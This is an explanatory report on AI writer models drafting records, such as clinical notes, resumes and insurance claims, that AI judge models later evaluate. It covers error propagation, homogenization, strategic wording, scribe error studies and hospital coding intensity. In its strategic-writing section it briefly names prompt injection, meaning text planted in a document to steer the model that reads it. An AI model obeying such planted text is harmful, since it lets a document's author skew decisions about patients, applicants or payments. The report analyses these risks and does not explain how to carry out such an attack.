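# When AI-written records become the evidence other AI systems judge

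## How one model's document becomes another model's evidence

Institutions decide many cases by reading documents. Hospitals bill from clinical notes, insurers approve treatments based on written requests, employers shortlist applicants from resumes, and journals accept or reject manuscripts partly on reviewers' reports. AI systems now draft all these kinds of documents, and other AI systems read them to score, rank, approve or deny. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) describe this pattern in hiring, where applicants refine resumes with the same sort of software that employers use to screen them. They see similar pairings in peer review, content moderation and customer service.

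The writer model is the system that drafts a record, and the judge model is the system that later reads it to score it, rank it or settle the case. A single product can do both jobs at different times. The judge model usually has no access to the patient, the applicant or the experiment, so its evidence is the record, including any errors or omissions the writer model made.

### How a language model writes and judges

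Writer and judge models are usually large language models, programs that have learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes their development in stages. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in that data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside its network when the predictions are wrong. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for example by training it on a specialized collection of documents or by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others.

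To produce a document, the trained model computes likely continuations of the text it is given (the prompt), appends one, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. This procedure favors plausible text, which is often true, but confirming that requires a separate check.

A writer model can start from a recording, as it does in ambient scribes, which are software that drafts clinical notes from the audio of medical visits. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone captures the sound, and the device digitizes it. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript and assigns each stretch of talk to a speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about format. Each stage works only on the previous stage's output. A gesture that nobody put into words is not recorded, and a clinician's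 question that the software attributes to the patient can appear in the note as something the patient reported.

A writer model can also start from a file, such as an old resume that needs rewriting for a new job, or from a prompt of a few lines. The less material it starts with, the more of the finished document comes from statistical patterns in other people's documents.

The judge model, too, receives a prompt, which contains the record, the criteria and the form the answer should take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, includes a sample prompt for rating a text from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the score, and another for choosing the better of two texts. Software can sort single scores into a ranking. Paired comparisons can be combined into a ranking through voting or a tournament, as *Small Reward Models via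 Backward Inference* (2026) describes. A judge model can also read a whole list at once and return it in order. The format can affect a person's result, because a score against a fixed cutoff depends only on that person's record, while a rival's better-worded file can lower their place in a ranking.

### The decision route and the training route

A record can influence later records by two routes. On the decision route, a judge model reads the record to help decide, for example, whether to pay a claim, treat a patient, shortlist an applicant or publish a paper. On the training route, the record becomes part of a later model's training data. The same clinical note can take both routes if an insurer's model reviews it and it is later added to a training set.

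Both routes start as open chains, in which one system's output becomes the next one's input. A chain closes into a loop when an output returns to an earlier component. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from dynamical systems theory, a branch of applied mathematics.

The decision route closes when decisions change how people write the next records. Suppose an insurer's judge model turns down a request for a scan because the request doesn't mention earlier physical therapy. The clinic adds a line about physical therapy to its standing instructions for the writer model, and the next hundred requests contain it. Pagan and colleagues separate a decision's effect on people's actual characteristics from its effect on the observable ones. Here, a judge model that sees only the requests cannot distinguish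 patients who now try physical therapy first from those whose requests merely gained the line. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome being predicted. A developer who ignores this effect will see it as an unwanted shift in the data and will keep retraining to catch up.

The training route becomes a loop when the newly trained model writes the next records. This happens when a model learns from clinical notes to write more notes, but not when it learns from them to forecast staffing needs. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop could form in a hospital. A patient has a subtle pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), but AI-assisted reports repeatedly come back with "no acute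 findings." The reports stay in the chart and later enter a training set, where they make the absence of disease look like the normal reading of such images. Over repeated rounds, training on the output of earlier models can reduce a model's variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse.

Machine-written text can be acceptable training data. In distillation, developers deliberately train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The hospital case differs because nobody chose the machine-written examples, and perhaps nobody can identify them afterward. Identifying them would require provenance, a record of who or what wrote each text and which source it came from.

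The two routes can also combine. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, hiring algorithms learn only about the skills of candidates the employer hired, so past decisions determine which data are available for future ones.

### Error propagation

Error propagation occurs when a mistake or omission in one document carries over into later documents or decisions. For example, a patient mentions that she stopped taking a blood thinner in March, but the note lists the drug as current. The referral letter and hospital summary that draw on the note then repeat the error.

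Small losses add up along such a chain. In an invented example, a recording becomes a transcript, the transcript becomes a note, and the note becomes a request to an insurer. If each of these three steps keeps a given fact with probability 0.97, the fact reaches the insurer with probability 0.97³, or about 0.91. If the request depends on twenty such facts, all twenty reach the insurer only about 16% of the time.

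This calculation holds only if losses are independent and nobody repairs them. A clinician who restored half of the losses at every step would raise one fact's chance of surviving from 0.91 to about 0.96. Independence is the less plausible assumption, because some facts, such as a hesitant aside or an unusual drug name, are harder to capture at every step. Losses then fall mostly on those facts, while routine ones nearly always survive.

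Repetition causes the opposite problem by making a surviving statement look better supported than it is. In a second invented example, a clinical note contains the statement that a patient has asthma. A summary repeats it from the note, and a letter repeats it from the summary. Before opening the file, a reader puts the probability of asthma at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Suppose the statement is ten times as likely to appear in the note of a patient with asthma as in that of a patient without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio.

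- With one source, 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, a probability of about 71%.
- With three independent sources, 0.25 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 250, a probability of about 99.6%.

The right answer is 71%, because the summary and the letter add nothing to the note. A reader who treats the three documents as independent evidence cuts the apparent chance of error from 29% to 0.4% without learning anything new about the patient. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a report that only relays existing evidence should not change the probability. The mistake has a long history in engineering and economics, where one name for it is "data incest," used in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013).

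Real documents are seldom pure copies. A lung specialist who re-examines the patient before repeating the diagnosis adds new evidence, which would be lost if every source were counted only once. When reports have normally distributed errors with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, k reports are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*). Three reports are therefore equivalent to three independent ones when ρ is 0, one and a half when ρ is 0.5, and one when ρ is 1. In the invented example, one and a half independent sources would put the probability of asthma at about 89%.

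Telling these cases apart is difficult. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts write different, detailed arguments, all based on a single credit-rating report. Each group submits three reports, perhaps with equal confidence. Bara proves that a judge cannot, in general, tell from the text alone which group wrote the reports. A more capable judge model has the same limit, because the missing information has to come from outside the text. Provenance can supply part of that information by showing that two reports share a source, but it cannot show how much the second report added.

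### Homogenization

Homogenization makes records more alike, so they carry less information about how cases differ. Suppose one patient describes a crushing weight on the chest since breakfast, and another describes a slight tightness that has come and gone for years. The writer model records both as "patient reports chest discomfort." Both notes are true, but a judge model can't use them to decide which patient a doctor should see first.

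Some uniformity is harmless or even useful. Removing spelling mistakes and digressions, for instance, may make cases easier to compare. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) distinguishes a shift from a collapse. In a shift, rewriting moves every case by the same amount. For example, every complaint might come out one degree milder, and a reader who learns this can correct for it. In a collapse, different cases end up as the same text, so a reader can't recover the difference from the text alone.

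*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) says that shared AI assistance may make each text easier to read while making texts as a whole less diverse. Writers may have little reason to object, because each of them benefits and the harm falls on whoever has to tell them apart.

### Strategic writing

Strategic writing is wording a record to win a favorable decision from the system that will judge it, whether or not the added content is true. For example, an applicant sees "stakeholder management" in a job advertisement and has the writer model add the phrase to a resume. The phrase may accurately describe the applicant's last job, but this is still strategic writing because the phrase was added to influence the judge model.

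*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the number of books in a home, which correlates with a child's success at school. An admissions office might therefore want to use it, but parents who hear of this can buy an attic full of unread books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a goal. The paper models the situation as a game in which a player named Jury publishes a decision rule and a player named Contestant may then alter his input at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who faces rejection will make any change that gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

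Writer models make it almost effortless to describe a qualification well, but they don't make it easier to earn one. Evidence that consists mostly of wording is therefore likely to lose its value first. The crudest tactic is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the document to steer the model that reads it.

### Why the remedies differ

Checking a note against its source, such as the recording or the medication list, can keep errors from spreading, preferably before other documents have drawn on the note. A homogenized note can pass this check because every sentence in it may be true. Homogenization is visible only across many records, and once different cases have been reduced to the same text, that text can't be used to recover the differences. To preserve them, a hospital would have to keep the patient's own words, or the measured value, beside the polished version.

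A strategically written record can be both accurate and distinctive, so the remedy for strategic writing is largely to change the decision rule. Hardt and colleagues design the rule by anticipating how people will respond to it. They regard secrecy as a weak defense because information about a rule leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. A fixed template with a slot for every required item should reduce omissions, but it also makes notes more alike and shows every writer what the judge model checks for.

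### What automation at both ends adds

Doctors were copying notes and applicants were stuffing resumes with keywords before language models could do either for them. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examines intensive-care notes from 2017 to 2022 that physicians had assembled from copied, templated and typed text. Fortune (2024) describes applicants who put keywords from the job posting into their resumes in tiny white letters, a trick that was already years old. The trick targets applicant tracking systems. Most of these systems extract the text, match it to the job criteria and rank or route the candidates, according to Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025).

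A writer model rephrases what it repeats, so the copy can look like independent support and is harder to detect than a pasted paragraph, which simple software can find by matching the words. A judge model responds to the whole text, including its style, so strategic writing has many more ways to influence it than a keyword filter, which responds to particular words. If the writer and judge are related models, they may make the same errors, and the judge may then miss the writer's mistakes. A judge model may also rate its own text above other text of equal quality, a tendency known as self-preference.

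There may also no longer be a person between the writer and the judge. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes an experimental setup in which a writer model produces a data science project, a "grader" model evaluates it, and the writer model revises it in response. If a clinic and an insurer connected their software in the same way, it could revise a request many times before anyone who knew the patient read it.

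## Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes and the tools that read them

When an ambient AI scribe drafts a clinical note, a clinician is usually still expected to read, correct and sign it before it becomes part of the record. Adoption has been fast, and *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts it at about 30% of physician practices. The paper also describes one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. How far a later reader can rely on these notes depends on what errors the drafts contain and how many the clinician catches before signing.

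### Where each kind of error enters

Information is first lost during recording, because patients communicate some of it without speaking. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on 100 simulated medication histories. A scribe with video and sound got 98% of 2,160 details right, compared with 81% with sound alone. For the strength and form of a medicine, accuracy fell from 97% to 28% without video, presumably because people hold up the box without reading out the label.

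Speech recognition also introduces errors, especially in drug names. In the cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-language software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A clinician will spot those errors at once, but a plausible wrong drug is easier to miss. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five products in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, and one replaced the Parkinson's drug entacapone with a seizure medicine. Topaz and colleagues note that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

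The software must also identify who is speaking. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft note from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Many transcript errors don't affect the note. Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five products and compared four products' transcripts with professional ones (the fifth product supplied only edited summaries). The transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, and 19.5% of them, or fewer than three per visit, did. The language model that writes the note can sometimes infer the right word from context. The notes averaged 16.4 errors across all five products. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most errors in the notes arise in the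 drafting step, when the model selects and condenses information.

A draft can leave out something relevant (an omission) or include something that nobody said (a hallucination). *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on eight acted consultations. Four of the seven added a diagnosis that the clinician hadn't made, usually an enlarged prostate. Each product tended to write summaries of about the same length whether the consultation took five minutes or eleven, so it compressed longer conversations more. Kuhn points to another error, in which the note keeps a statement that the patient later corrected.

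Finally, the clinician edits and signs the draft, which can remove errors from any earlier step if the clinician notices them. Getting the text into the health record may take further work. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an English pilot in which clinicians with a stand-alone scribe on a phone had to copy the text across by hand. Clinicians in the pilot also changed how they spoke so that the software would pick up their reasoning.

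### What happens to an interpreter's mistakes

Visits with an interpreter make error propagation easier to study, because researchers can plant a known mistake and look for it in the note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five visits in Spanish and English with a total of 20 interpreter errors: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. Half affected the words of the patient or a child's caregiver, and half affected the clinician's.

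Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted as the patient, the clinician and the interpreter in the recordings. In August 2025 the team played these to two commercial scribes. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, and vendor B's used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Two investigators read the notes independently and agreed on 39 of 40 judgments about whether a mistake had carried over.

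| Planted mistakes | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor A, stricter count | Vendor B, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| In the patient's speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In the clinician's speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
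| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The stricter count comes from a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a result depends on a debatable choice, here how to treat cases like the following. A patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear very well and sometimes had an annoying ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. Vendor B's note also mentioned only the ringing, while Vendor A's note described the ringing and added "with no other hearing problems."

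Vendor A's version is worse for anyone who reads the note later, because it rules out hearing problems and so gives the next clinician or model a reason not to ask about them. A note that didn't mention hearing would leave open whether the subject came up.

Something similar happened when the clinician asked about bright-red blood and black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having either symptom. Rabotin and colleagues counted these false denials as propagated errors, because the interpreter's omission had changed what the clinician would read. If one calls them hallucinations instead, the totals fall to 45% and 55%, as in the right-hand columns.

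The microphone picked up the Spanish as well as the English, so the scribes could have recovered what the interpreter left out, and vendor A's sometimes did. When a caregiver said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, the interpreter mentioned only the cough. Vendor A's note still included the wheezing, but vendor B's included only the cough. The software may handle English better because it was trained mostly on English, or it may give some speakers more weight than others. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether the Spanish was lost in transcription or in drafting.

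The low rates for the clinician's speech are only partly reassuring, because a mistake that stays out of the notes can still reach the patient. In one scene, the clinician recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four hours, which allows up to 12 tablets a day instead of 8. Both notes recorded six hours, so the study counted the mistake as not propagated. Anyone who checked the chart after an overdose would find the clinician's correct instructions, not what the patient was told.

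Twenty planted mistakes are too few to rank the products, whose totals differ by a single error. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The scripted scenes can't show how often real interpreters make such mistakes. The study also didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. A clinician who speaks no Spanish would have written down the interpreter's version too, so the 80% and 100% for patients' speech don't show that a scribe does worse than a person. Vendors change their models without notice, so the results apply to the August 2025 versions.

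### Why published error rates differ so much

Reported hallucination rates in studies of medical summarization range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. They recruited 50 doctors, and two reviewers checked each note sentence by sentence. Because GPT-4 worked from written transcripts, the rate doesn't include errors caused by microphones or speech recognition. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a London company, and adapted their initial prompts from its product.

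Taylor and colleagues studied real visits, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* tested two products in simulated visits, and its results appear in Kuhn's review.

| Evaluation | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from written transcripts | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences; omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
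| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five products | 26.3% of key clinical facts missing or wrong |
| Draper and colleagues | 8 acted consultations, seven products | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per visit, depending on the product |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | Omissions in 18% of notes; hallucinations in 11.5% |
| *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* | 44 drafts from simulated visits, two products | At least one error in 70% of notes; 2.9 errors per note on average |

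The Asgari study's 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence, so it isn't necessarily better than the 11.5%. The study's notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹) would contain at least one. Hallucinations probably cluster in some notes, which would lower that figure, but the Asgari study may well still have the higher rate per note.

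The two Asgari rates also have different denominators: sentences in the notes for hallucinations, and sentences in the transcripts for omissions. The 3.45% omission rate works out to 3.8 omissions per note. It understates the share of clinical content left out, because its denominator includes small talk that a good note should omit. Anderson and colleagues counted only key clinical facts, which is one reason their figure is much higher.

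Error rates per visit depend on how much there was to record and how the drafts were checked. Consultations averaged about 7 minutes in the Draper study and more than 13 in the Anderson study. The physicians in the Taylor study judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed details they had forgotten.

Error rates can also vary widely around the average. The one free product that Anderson and colleagues tested missed or garbled 46.1% of the key facts, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial products. In the Asgari study, a set-up that first extracted a list of facts from the transcript produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. An earlier set-up without that step produced 4, and one of the best later set-ups produced 1.

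The studies agree much more closely on the pattern of errors. Omissions made up 76.3% of errors in the Anderson study and 83.8% in the Draper study. Hallucinations were rarer but more often serious. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 44% of hallucinations met that standard, against 16.7% of omissions. Omissions still accounted for most of the major errors, 286 against 84 hallucinations, because they were so common.

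The most dangerous error in the Anderson study was a weakened treatment plan. A clinician treating pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. The free product's note changed this to considering admission and starting antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

All these tests used products from 2025 or earlier, and the Asgari study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models may make fewer errors, so these error rates are poor estimates for a scribe a hospital buys today.

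### How AI drafts compare with notes written by people

Human-written notes have gaps too. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home care in which about half the patient problems nurses and patients discussed never reached the record. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. One of their best AI set-ups did better, with 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. However, they refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to test them, so the set-up might do worse on new visits.

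Many comparisons use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, in which reviewers score a note from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness, organization and brevity. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They were better organized (4.67 against 3.89) and more thorough (4.56 against 3.94), but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83).

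Larger comparisons have had mixed results. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In a blinded comparison of 97 visits included in Kuhn's review, AI notes were more thorough and better organized than the specialists' own, but wordier and more likely to contain hallucinations.

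These quality scores are reasonable evidence that AI drafts read well, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because accuracy is only one item on the scale and good organization can offset a false statement. In the Anderson study, the five products averaged 36 out of 45 even though about a quarter of the key facts were missing or wrong. The product with the fewest such errors ranked fourth on quality.

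### Models that read the signed note

After a note is signed, other software uses it. Hospitals and insurers use it in billing, and it may later become training data. The chart summarizer may be the tool that most directly affects the patient's care. It is a writer model that condenses existing notes into the main points for a busy clinician.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied a summarizer that the software company Epic had built into its health record system. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers of these comments found 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information, 20 about confusing content and 5 about hallucinations or other erroneous statements. One physician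 pointed out that a summary omitted a patient's kidney transplant evaluation, even though one of its source notes mentioned it.

In another comment, the physician reported that a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was described as severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. The article's discussion section reverses the two, but the physician's comment is the more direct evidence. Understating the narrowing could delay treatment, and a clinician who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

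These counts aren't error rates, because the comments were optional and a physician could notice an omission only by knowing or checking what the notes contained. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) at once, which led to 27 further complaints. Newer models can take in far more text, which removes one cause of omissions, but the transplant evaluation was missing even though the model had the relevant note.

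One comparison with doctors was more favorable to AI. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and primary care doctors each summarize 70 simulated records in about 100 words. Other doctors rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's. Accuracy was similar, and GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information. It took a median of 16 seconds, while the doctors needed about 7 minutes just to read a record. The raters weren't supposed to know who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, which could have influenced their scores.

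The one error that a rater labeled a hallucination was an invented reason for a dose change. GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was worsening. The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. The dose in the note was right, but a later reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the disease.

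Both studies checked summaries against the notes, so they could miss errors that the summaries copied from the notes. Suppose a summarizer reads vendor A's note from the interpreter study and writes "ringing in right ear, hearing otherwise normal." A reviewer who compares the summary with the note would mark it correct, even though the patient had complained of poor hearing. To find the combined error rate, researchers would have to compare the summary with the original visit.

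None of the evaluations described here does that, and none follows a single error from an AI-drafted note through an AI summary to a medical decision. The Kahl study doesn't report whether a scribe had drafted any of the notes. There is some evidence for each step, but how often an error passes through all of them is unknown.

The closest documented harms come from older dictation software, where only one step separated the error from the decision. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which the software transcribed a doctor's "normal vascular flow" as "no vascular flow," which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, an error about a tumor's location led to surgery in the wrong place.

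### How much the clinician's review catches

Hospitals rely on the clinician to stop errors before they spread. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that this works only if the clinician is good at finding errors in a draft and takes the time to look. They argue that the published evidence doesn't establish either, because most studies of AI scribes in use have measured time saved and burnout.

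In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Physicians may have read the drafts they left unedited, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm, and the editing figures don't show whether physicians corrected such errors in the thousands of notes they didn't rate.

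*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to 200 notes from another University of California hospital system. Most of the edits concerned medical content. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, while only 7.2% concerned tone or degree of certainty. Clinicians who edit do correct facts, as when one changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg." However, the sample included only edited notes, and a list of corrections doesn't include the errors that clinicians missed.

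Evidence from related tasks suggests that human review misses important errors. Anderson and colleagues cite research on dictated notes in which clinically significant errors remained after both a professional transcriptionist and a physician had reviewed them. They also cite a simulation in which clinicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and often failed to notice medically relevant mistakes. Omissions, the most common error, are also likely to be the hardest to catch, because nothing on the screen shows them and the clinician has to remember the conversation to notice what is missing.

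*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that clinicians are legally responsible for the notes they sign, whether or not they used AI, which gives them a reason to be careful. There were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero." Clinicians also need time to check their notes, and Topaz and colleagues warn that employers may reduce that time by responding to the promised time savings with more scheduled patients.

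Researchers could test reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find, which Raka and colleagues propose for training doctors. For real visits, comparing signed notes with the audio would be a better test, but none of the evaluations described here does this. The medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had clinicians audit random notes and report any problems themselves, which can't reveal errors those clinicians overlook. Taylor and colleagues suggest checking drafts against recorded transcripts in future work.

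Such audits require someone to keep the recordings. Kuhn notes that stored audio, transcripts and drafts can become evidence in a lawsuit, and they also contain private conversations. A hospital may therefore prefer to delete the material an audit needs. The auditor would also have to understand the languages spoken during the visit. An auditor who spoke only English could listen to the visit about the ringing ear and find nothing wrong with vendor B's note, because the complaint about poor hearing is only in the Spanish part of the recording.

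## Hospital documentation software and insurers' claims software

In the United States, a signed clinical note also helps determine how much the clinic or hospital earns. The insurer usually sees a claim first, a list of standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Human coders or software derive those codes from the note. Coding intensity is how severe or complex a group of patients or visits looks from its codes. It rises when patients are sicker, when clinicians record conditions they used to leave out, and when records are exaggerated. The codes can look identical in all three cases, so hospitals and insurers can disagree about what caused an increase.

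### How a note becomes a payment

Doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, shown by the last digit of the billing code. The codes run from 99202 to 99205 for new patients and from 99211 to 99215 for established ones. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. If a doctor adjusts the drugs for two long-standing illnesses, a note that covers both illnesses and the reasons for each change may justify level 4, while a hurried note on the same visit may support only level 3. Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, calculates payment by multiplying the relative value units (RVUs) assigned to each service by a dollar rate.

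Insurers mostly pay a fixed amount for a hospital stay, depending on the patient's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. Many DRGs have tiers. A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a higher tier, which pays more because such patients normally need more care (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, 2026). Under the official rules quoted in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a hospital can report a secondary diagnosis only if it affects the patient's care, for instance by requiring clinical evaluation, and old conditions with no bearing on the stay don't count.

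Extra diagnoses can cost an insurer money in its employer business but earn it money in Medicare Advantage, the program in which private plans cover Medicare patients. The government pays each plan a fixed amount per member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses, so a fuller note brings the plan more money. The doctor receives a share only if the contract with the plan provides for one, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*.

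Hospitals and insurers now use AI at each stage. An AI scribe drafts the note, and coding software then reads it alongside lab results and older records and proposes codes. A human coder usually reviews the suggestions, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) describes some newer tools that assign codes on their own. Insurers' software then screens the claims and can reduce or refuse payment. The coding tool acts as a judge model when it decides what the note supports, then as a writer model when it produces the claim.

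Wennberg and colleagues cite a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations, in which 60% were testing or fully using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) reports that health systems and insurers hope these tools will cut administrative waste. Vendors also sell them as a source of income. One advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and another advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. Dai and colleagues cite a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with scribes.

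### The Blue Cross analysis of March 2026

The most detailed case against hospitals' coding comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. Wennberg and colleagues at its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, studied claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They included only DRGs with more than one tier and called a stay complex if its code indicated a complication.

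They first sorted hospitals by how fast the share of complex stays had grown. In the top 10%, that share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other 90%, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

They then looked for a diagnosis with a treatment that shows up reliably in claims, and chose anemia from heavy bleeding after childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a blood transfusion. For this they grouped hospitals differently, separating those where the diagnosis had grown by at least 30% from the others. (Some press coverage, including Becker's *BCBS study*, merges this group with the top 10% for complexity.)

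| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals: coded anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: coded anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat, but in the fast-growth hospitals the rate rose by half, though from a low base. Out of every 100 admissions, 8.3 more had the diagnosis and 0.4 more had a transfusion.

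One Blue Cross insurer also audited patient charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions coded with anemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The insurer reviewed cases with its own obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

The team estimated the trend's cost by comparing what stays in 2024–2025 cost with what they would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. In an invented example, the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, and a complex stay pays $4,000 more than other stays. The 50 additional complex stays add 50 × $4,000, or $200,000. This calculation removes the effect of price increases, but it attributes the whole shift to coding, including any part that came from sicker patients.

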